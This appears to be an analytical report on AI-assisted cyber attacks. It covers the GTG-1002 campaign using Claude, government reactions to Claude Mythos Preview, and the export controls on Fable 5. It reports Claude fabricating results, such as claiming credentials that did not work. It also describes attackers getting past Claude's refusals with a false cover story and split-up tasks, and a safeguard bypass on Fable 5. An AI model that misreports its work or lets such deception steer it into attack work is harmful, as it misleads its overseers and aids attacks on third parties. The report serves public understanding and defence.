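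People stepped in at a few important points to decide whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of its requests. It is not clear what this is a percentage of. Anthropic's report puts the human share at 10–20% of "total effort", but in its two examples people account for somewhere between 1% and 14% of the working time. A month later, Anthropic's witness in Congress described the 80–90% as a share of the work humans previously had to do.

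Whichever is meant, the figure does not measure how much AI added to the attackers' capabilities. Ordinary scanning programs also send thousands of requests without a person approving each one, so an attacker without AI might have automated a large share of the operations.

Claude also made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check whatever it reported, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

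### What the incident added

Whether the campaign revealed anything new about Claude's capability depends on what earlier evaluations had found. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, described those findings to Congress in December. Two years earlier, models had failed most basic cyber security tasks. A year later they had begun to complete them reliably, and in 2025 they had beaten humans in some competitions. Graham called the campaign "one data point on a trendline", according to the official hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

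If so, Claude's individual skills should not have surprised Anthropic. Graham also told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques, and the group relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers also use. But his summary is weak evidence of what Anthropic knew beforehand, since he gave it after the event and did not name or date any test.

Winning a competition also differs from working through real companies' networks over several days. The campaign showed that Claude could link many stages of an attack in live networks. Anthropic wrote that it had expected such capabilities to develop, but that the speed of their development stood out.

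The model's performance was partly due to the group's framework, which tracked the attack and passed results from one stage to the next. Like the university team that tested the fictional Heron, the group had found a way to get more out of the same model.

The incident provided more new evidence about intent. In the 2024 cases, state groups had used chatbots much as an office worker might. GTG-1002 had set up a framework, a large set of accounts and a private network to hide where its requests came from, so at least one state-sponsored group evidently thought a commercial AI model was worth this much effort.

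The campaign also exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. The attackers got around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests by telling it a false story and dividing up the task, and Anthropic took up to two weeks from the first confirmed attack to detect the campaign. Other labs had similar problems. In its report of 5 November, Google described a Chinese group that got Gemini to help by pretending to take part in a hacking competition.

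Graham gave Congress a preliminary estimate that one human operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team. This comes closer to measuring uplift than the 80–90% figure does, but he did not explain how Anthropic calculated it. Anthropic also did not estimate how many of the 30 targets the group would have broken into without Claude. If the "handful" of successful break-ins means five, the success rate was one in six. A human team might have had a lower rate, or it might have chosen fewer targets and had a higher one.

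Anthropic's report went further and suggested that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now potentially carry out such large attacks. The campaign could not show this, because GTG-1002, the group behind it, was well-resourced and professional. It is much better evidence for the narrower claim in Graham's written statement in December, that current models could make "dedicated, sophisticated groups" more capable.

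### Officials and Congress

American politicians and former officials reacted within days. Senator Chris Murphy wrote on X, "This is going to destroy us", and called for AI regulation to become a national priority. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, found the news chilling but wrote that people in the field had been "expecting [it] for years". Jen Easterly, another former CISA head, warned that attackers would soon automate the parts of their work that need little creativity or expertise.

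Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*, which collected these reactions, reported that experts had expected fully autonomous attacks in 12 to 18 months and concluded that they would now come sooner. That may be right, but people still made the main decisions in GTG-1002, so it was not yet a fully autonomous attack and did not disprove the British forecast that fully automated attacks were unlikely by 2027.

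The House Committee on Homeland Security described the operation more carefully, as "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous", in the full title of its statement *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). In that statement, on 26 November, it asked Anthropic, Google and the security company Quantum Xchange to testify. CyberScoop reported that the committee commended Anthropic in its letter for disclosing the campaign and asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear. Graham appeared in his place.

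Two of the committee's subcommittees held the hearing on 17 December 2025. Members concentrated on Anthropic's report, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, told Graham that people already understood how serious the matter was, but the report "really put a light on where we are at". This suggests the report mattered to him at least partly because of the attention it drew.

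Some Democrats cited the campaign to criticise President Trump's recent decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Seth Magaziner asked how anyone could defend the decision when China had just launched the first known AI-powered cyber attack against US organisations. Graham's written statement, however, described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may have been American, but the statement does not establish that China had attacked the United States.

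Magaziner also asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the attackers had hidden their location, split the work into harmless-looking pieces and lied to the model. When Magaziner asked whether the country needed a minimum standard for safeguards, Royal Hansen of Google pointed to the voluntary framework his company had published.

Graham asked for more government testing of models, better ways to share threat information, and more help for defenders. Josh Brecheen, who chaired the other subcommittee, asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security he should thank for working with Anthropic. Graham did not name one and offered to follow up. Axios reported that Ogles hinted his subcommittee might set up a working group.

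### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic improved the classifiers that scan the use of Claude for signs of cyber attacks. It also began prototyping systems to spot autonomous attacks early, and worked on ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. These changes address the weaknesses that GTG-1002 had exploited. A filter that examines one request at a time will probably miss an attack if each request looks harmless.

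Neither Anthropic's report nor Graham's written statement mentions a change in the formal safety level of any Claude model. The report says the attack informed Anthropic's "cyber harm policy frameworks" but doesn't explain how. The incident would not automatically have led to a higher safety level, because most of what Anthropic learned concerned safeguards and intent.

Anthropic's public description of the threat changed. It wrote that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had "dropped substantially" and that security teams should assume that a fundamental change had occurred. It still justified releasing such models, arguing that the abilities GTG-1002 had misused also made Claude crucial for defence. Its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the case.

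That example shows that Claude helps defenders as well as attackers, but not that it helps defenders more. The investigators were Anthropic employees with full access to the records of the attack. A company that GTG-1002 broke into would have lacked those records and, in many cases, staff who knew how to use Claude for such work.

### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

Some outside researchers doubted that the campaign had been very effective, because Claude had made false claims about stolen data and login details. Others complained that Anthropic had shared too little information that defenders could use, such as sample prompts. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* describes both objections, but argues that the campaign was novel in its speed and that the methods will improve.

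The complaint about missing details is justified for the public report. Security companies that describe an attack often publish technical indicators, such as the internet addresses or files the attackers used, so that others can search their own systems for them. Anthropic's report contains no such indicators. It also doesn't name any victims, so outsiders cannot compare its account with the victims' records.

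Graham told Congress that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI labs. The indicators would have helped those partners look for the group, but they did not let the public check Anthropic's account. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the prompts, since other attackers could have copied them.

The attribution to China also depends on Anthropic's word. Graham cited technical evidence from the network that hid the attackers, targets of the kind China was known to pursue, and working patterns that matched Chinese office hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. The targets and working patterns are circumstantial evidence, and another group could imitate them. The technical evidence may be stronger, but Anthropic did not publish it.

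The critics can also point to Anthropic's commercial interests. Its report advised security teams to try using AI, which Anthropic sells, for defence. Graham's written statement called for continued limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He argued that the campaign was evidence for these limits, because Anthropic could catch the attackers only while they had to use an American model. His argument may be sound, but it gave Anthropic a reason to emphasise how serious the campaign was.

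However, the report also includes details that would not help Anthropic sell Claude. Anthropic admitted that the attackers had deceived the model with a false story, that the model had invented results, and that most of the attacks had failed. A company seems unlikely to make up an incident like this, so the basic facts (that a group misused Claude against many targets and got into a few) deserve a good deal of confidence. The estimates of 80–90% and a ten-person team deserve less, because only Anthropic could make them and it did not publish the data behind them.

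Later disclosures were easier to check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It includes technical indicators and the names of the attackers' malware. Anthropic also noted that Microsoft published its own report in July on one of the methods the group used to steal data and deliver malware. This does not confirm the account of GTG-1002, but it shows that a lab can publish more without giving attackers a complete guide.

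### What later misuse looked like

OpenAI's next major report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026), gave a less dramatic picture. Like OpenAI's earlier reports, it stated that attackers typically combined AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts. Many of the cases were covert attempts to influence public opinion. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI and Anthropic were describing different users and kinds of misuse.

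*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view than single cases can, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein, who all work for Anthropic, compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. They gave up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help and through which product, and up to 30 for actual or potential damage.

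Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67% used it to develop malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between systems inside a network they had already entered (lateral movement). GTG-1002 used it for lateral movement and received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because its framework linked the techniques with little human help.

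This makes GTG-1002 a poor guide to what a typical attacker was doing with Claude in 2025. But the campaign's high score is not independent evidence of its importance, because Anthropic designed the scoring system after studying the campaign and would probably have changed any system that rated it as ordinary.

The study found that the share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers read this as a sign that attackers were using AI for more dangerous work, but they accept that better detection may have contributed. For detection alone to explain the rise, it would have had to improve much more for higher-risk accounts than for low-risk ones. Suppose that in each half-year 100 higher-risk and 200 low-risk accounts misuse Claude. In the first half, Anthropic catches 30 of the higher-risk accounts and 60 of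 the others, so a third of the accounts it bans are higher-risk. In the second half, it catches 75 of the higher-risk accounts and 60 of the others, which raises the share to 56% with no change in what attackers do.

Anthropic would have had to become two and a half times better at finding the higher-risk accounts and no better at finding the rest. That would be a large change, but it is conceivable. After GTG-1002, in the second half of the study, Anthropic improved its detection of this kind of activity. The incident may therefore have raised the measured risk partly by changing what Anthropic looked for.

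Some evidence also suggests that attackers' behaviour changed. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% from the first half of the year to the second, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Better detection could explain some of this too, if it made activity inside networks easier to notice.

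The study has other limits. The researchers included only banned accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, so the study cannot show whether the total number of attackers was growing, although they list such growth among their findings. They also do not break the rise down by model version. If attackers switched to more capable models during the year, the rise was not measured at a constant level of model capability. Claude itself graded the attackers' technical skill, but leaving that grade out of the score hardly changed the ranking.

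By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the method it first described in the GTG-1002 case had spread to "every class of actors" it investigated. Free software now reproduced much of what the Chinese group had built itself. In one case, criminals who had broken into a software company took login tokens for more than 40 of its corporate customers' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A political activist also used stolen access to AI models to sustain a campaign against several victims.

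These cases provide some of the evidence about less well-resourced attackers that was missing in November 2025. But they come from the same company, Anthropic, which chose them because they were notable rather than typical, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. They also don't contradict everything companies reported in 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) sums up the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Microsoft's description of AI as a productivity tool could still apply, but a tool that lets one person do the work of ten can make an attacker far more dangerous even if they learn nothing new.

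The attackers in the September report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and pointed to their safeguards, which greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Limited early access may also explain the lack of misuse on Mythos, since most attackers would not have had an account.

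## What moved governments when Claude Mythos Preview was announced?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only selected partners use it, because of the model's ability to break into software. The US Treasury secretary met bank chiefs about the model the same day, and officials in Britain and New Zealand issued warnings over the next 16 days. These governments were reacting to the announcement of the model's capabilities, although nobody had publicly reported a crime involving it.

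The comparison with GTG-1002 is imperfect because officials may have been readier to believe Anthropic in April after knowing for five months that a state-sponsored group had used an earlier Claude model for spying. But the British open letter, the New Zealand guidance and the US executive order that followed do not mention that campaign or any other case of AI misuse.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* mentions that researchers used Mythos to exploit Apple's main security features, and that Google disrupted the first attack campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI. The Apple work was a demonstration, and the attack campaign has no reported link to Mythos.

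### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Over a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

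Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and the second worried Anthropic more. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and join these into a complete attack. This was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. Attackers need a working exploit. Defenders can repair a flaw without one, though it has some use for them because it proves that the flaw is real and shows how urgent the repair is.

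Anthropic said it would need better safeguards before it could offer models of this kind widely, and planned to test these safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. Meanwhile, it gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The project's 12 launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

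Anthropic described the model as both a danger to cybersecurity and a help to defenders. In a draft blog post that leaked before the announcement, it warned of models that could exploit vulnerabilities "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the published announcement, it also described the danger, but added that the same abilities made AI "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws" and that Glasswing could help give defenders a lasting advantage.

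The two readings are compatible if they refer to different periods. According to the summary in daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic argued in its longer technical post that attackers might benefit more during the transition and defenders in the long run. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, extra searching likewise helps attackers first and defenders later. Over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, according to the same summary, so the transition had hardly begun.

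### What the British test showed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) soon had its own results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports how the model performed on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

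The simulation had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have. The model was also not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have produced a better score.

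Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI later reported that it had succeeded in three of 10 attempts, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The first test may have accurately measured a weaker version of the model. Epoch AI points out that some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April.

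### How officials responded

The first known official response came before AISI had published anything. At a meeting on 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large banks about Mythos and similar models, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed on Fox News that the meeting had taken place, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He added that the bankers were already in town for other meetings, which may partly explain why this one happened so quickly.

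Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with US officials before the announcement. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the bank meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". That is plausible, but it is the firm's inference. Officials may have seen private test results or relied on Anthropic's account.

On 15 April, two British ministers told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They also cited AISI's estimate that AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, so they were responding to a trend as well as to one model. They asked companies to take the same measures they would have recommended for protection from ordinary attacks: discuss cyber security at board level, get a basic security certificate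 and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings.

Six days later, the communications regulator Ofcom described the same test differently. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) told operators of essential services that AISI had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. The results are consistent with both descriptions, because Mythos averaged only six more steps than Opus 4.6 but was the first model to take over the whole network. Neither letter mentioned that the network had no defenders, which would have helped companies judge their own risk more than either description did.

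The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was more hopeful at the government's CYBERUK conference on 22 April. He said there was an opportunity for AI "to be a net positive for cyber defence", but warned that it was already making existing vulnerabilities faster to find and exploit (ADS Advance, *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously*, 2026). He had written earlier that month that the longer-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers used such tools (Digital Watch, *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*).

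In an interview with Sky News that day, Horne also called models like Mythos "warning shots" and urged organisations to act with "10 times urgency" (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*). But he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the models were exposing more vulnerabilities without finding new kinds of attack.

Financial regulators had meanwhile put Mythos on their agenda. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported plans for meetings with the Treasury, the NCSC and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, and said Wall Street banks had begun testing the model. After meeting on 22 April, a group convened by the Bank of England called the industry "prepared" for such models, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos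 Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

On 15 May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury warned in a joint statement that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and more cheaply. The warning does not strictly contradict the April statement, since banks could be prepared for very capable attackers. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed, at the request of the Bank's governor, to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

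On 23 April, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), which describes how attackers could find and exploit more vulnerabilities, then suggests that defenders use AI to check their own code. It attributes the claims about Mythos to Anthropic, so readers can tell that the agency had not verified them. The June follow-up, *Frontier AI* (2026), advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in and explains how to use AI safely to search for flaws.

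### The US executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by praising American innovation and then directs agencies to strengthen the defence of government systems. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes, and directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

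Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The scheme is voluntary, and the section that creates it rules out using it to require licences. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. A model's cyber capabilities therefore give the government a reason both to examine it early and to help defenders obtain it.

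The order does not name Mythos or any misuse incident, so the evidence that Mythos prompted it is circumstantial. The background section of the House Republican Policy Committee's one-page note on the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), links to an article about Mythos. This shows that some of Trump's allies in Congress connected the two, but not what prompted the White House to act.

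The changes between the draft and the final order are better documented. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found that the May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The only other notable difference it found was a consulting role for the commerce secretary. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) also found the final text nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May.

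Industry pressure probably did more to shorten the access period than a lower estimate of what the models could do. On the day the draft leaked, Cheng and colleagues described Mythos Preview's exploit-writing as a step change over earlier models. The order imposed no export controls, and the controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came later.

### Which reading came first

| Date (2026) | Source and audience | First emphasis | What follows |
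|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic, to software companies and the public | Defensive: a project to secure critical software | The danger if such abilities spread |
| 15 April | Kendall and Jarvis, to business leaders | Offensive: AI can do work that once needed expert criminals | Only a passing mention of AI's advantages |
| 22 April | Horne in ADS Advance, to security professionals | Defensive: AI could be a net positive | Attackers will use it too |
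| 22 April | Jarvis, at the same conference | Offensive: AI is automating attacks | An appeal to AI labs to help build national defences |
| 23 April | New Zealand's NCSC, to managers and network defenders | Offensive: attackers can find and exploit more flaws | Defenders can check their own code |
| 2 June | Trump's order in the Federal Register, to US agencies | Defensive: innovation and stronger systems | Early government access and prosecutions |

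Differences in the evidence about capability cannot explain why some statements started with the threat and others with the benefits. The British officials had all seen the same AISI test by 22 April, and Jarvis and Horne addressed the same conference on the same day. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (Jarvis, 2026), Jarvis used the threat to argue for £90 million of new spending and a security pledge for large companies. He and Kendall had also opened their letter with the threat before asking businesses to act. Anthropic was launching a project for defenders, and Trump's order began by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", so both had reason to start with the benefits.

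Six texts are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that what officials wanted from their audience influenced which reading they put first. The order is therefore weak evidence of who they expected to gain more from AI. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, the AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced a joint article by the institute and the NCSC that set out the defensive reading. British officials did not, then, invent that reading to calm people after the announcement.

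### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

Some sceptics compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored similarly on several cyber tests and had launched without a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those tests had used the weaker early version of Mythos, and others were too easy to separate the two models. When Epoch combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of exploit-writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is still some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence than if the two models were equally capable.

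The sceptics have a stronger case on finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. The security company AISLE also claimed that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw that somebody has already found may be much easier than searching a large program for it, so AISLE's result does not show that those models could have replaced Mythos.

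Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, though it found no new classes of vulnerability. Across 21 organisations that Epoch tracked, disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for far more searching, which could raise the number of flaws found without any change in capability. For example, if a company checked 100 programs with an older model and found 20 flaws, four times the budget might let it check 400 similar programs with the same model and find 80.

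Anthropic also had something to gain from the alarm. In the announcement, it advertised a product that participants would pay for once their credits ran out, and argued that the United States must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, which would benefit an American AI company. Its partners' praise is not fully independent, since Anthropic chose them and subsidised their use of the model. However, holding back general release probably cost it sales.

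More importantly, outsiders could check part of Anthropic's case. Maintainers had fixed the flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel that the announcement described. For many other flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints of the details. Once it reveals those details, anyone can confirm that it had them in April, but until then a hash cannot show whether a flaw is real or serious.

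AISI's test and Epoch's analysis make it hard to dismiss the claims about exploit-writing as publicity. The claim of a similar leap in finding flaws is less well supported. Testing it would mean giving Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same code and budget, then counting the real flaws each one found.

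## Why did the US government restrict Claude Fable 5 and then reverse itself?

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government acted because researchers at Amazon had demonstrated a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had publicly reported an attack that used their technique. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, and the only technical change Anthropic described was a new filter.

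This case comes closest to one in which the assessment changed while the model's capability did not. According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5, and the government did not object. Three days after the release, the government wanted the model withdrawn.

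### From release to recall

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders.

Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass soon after finding it. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to hurt the company.

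Accounts of the next day differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. An official said the two sides had already talked for hours. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem.

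Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. Under its terms, the company needed a licence to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

| Date (2026) | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
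|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 11 June | Jassy tells officials about the bypass | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department imposes controls | None | None |
| 26 June | Government approves limited use of Mythos 5 | None | Selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls | None until the next day | Selected US organisations |
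| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new filter | The public | Selected US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

### Two readings of the same output

Officials believed the bypass gave users access to dangerous capabilities. After talks with Anthropic on 15 June, they still thought users could disable some of Fable 5's safeguards and reach the stronger cyber capabilities of Mythos, according to a WIRED report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds with the White House* (2026). In his letter, Lutnick had warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports.

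Anthropic thought the officials had misunderstood what they were looking at. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described a narrow bypass that had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The first statement had left this out, although it mattered to the dispute.

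Anthropic had shown Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. She wrote on X, "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, *'It's not a jailbreak'*, 2026). She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only known flaws and flaws they had planted in code themselves. The researchers reported no new vulnerabilities in real software, according to the Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

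In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argued that defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day. She thought any attempt to stop Fable 5 from helping with this would make the model worse for defence.

She is right that defenders need such output, but that doesn't settle whether the technique was a jailbreak. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block such output, and the technique got past them, so in that sense it was one. Anthropic had set the filters to stop many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls these extra refusals a safety margin, and argues that the bypasses reported so far reached only into the margin or slightly beyond it.

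The two sides disagreed partly because Anthropic and Moussouris judged what the model had produced, while officials seem to have worried more about what else it might produce, since Anthropic itself had said for two months that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. By this reasoning, a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same hole in a weaker model's, because it could expose more dangerous capabilities.

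That worry is coherent, but it needs evidence that the bypass enables serious misuse. Amazon's tests, as Moussouris describes them, could provide little such evidence because the researchers did not try to find unknown flaws in real software. The existence of a narrow bypass was also unsurprising, since Anthropic had warned at launch that probably no model could resist every jailbreak.

Suppose officials thought there was a 10% chance that somebody could broadly bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Suppose they also thought testers were 95% likely to find a narrow bypass within days if a broad one was possible, and 90% likely if it was not. By Bayes' rule, Amazon's discovery of a narrow bypass should then have raised their estimate to about 10.5%. If they had trusted the safeguards more, and thought testers were only 50% likely to find a narrow bypass when a broad one was impossible, the discovery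 should have raised their estimate further, to about 17%.

### Could older models do the same?

Anthropic tried to settle the matter by giving other models the tasks from Amazon's report. It found that "many less capable models" could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration. These models included GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and five Claude models, among them the small Haiku 4.5.

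If this is correct, the demonstrated uplift was close to zero, because someone who wanted these results could have got them from a model already on the market. Controls on Claude would also have done little to stop Chinese military intelligence from getting them, since it could use Kimi.

The comparison is less informative about what Fable 5 might have done with harder tasks. The exploit demonstration was easy enough for Haiku 4.5, so it could not have revealed the advantage that Anthropic claims for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". This is a fair description of Amazon's results, but to rule out such exposure altogether, somebody would have had to try the technique on targets that only the strongest models can handle.

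How reliably a model can do a task also matters, but Anthropic's post does not give the number of attempts or the success rates. Two models may both be able to find a flaw, but an attacker would much prefer one that finds it in nine out of 10 attempts to one that finds it in one out of 50.

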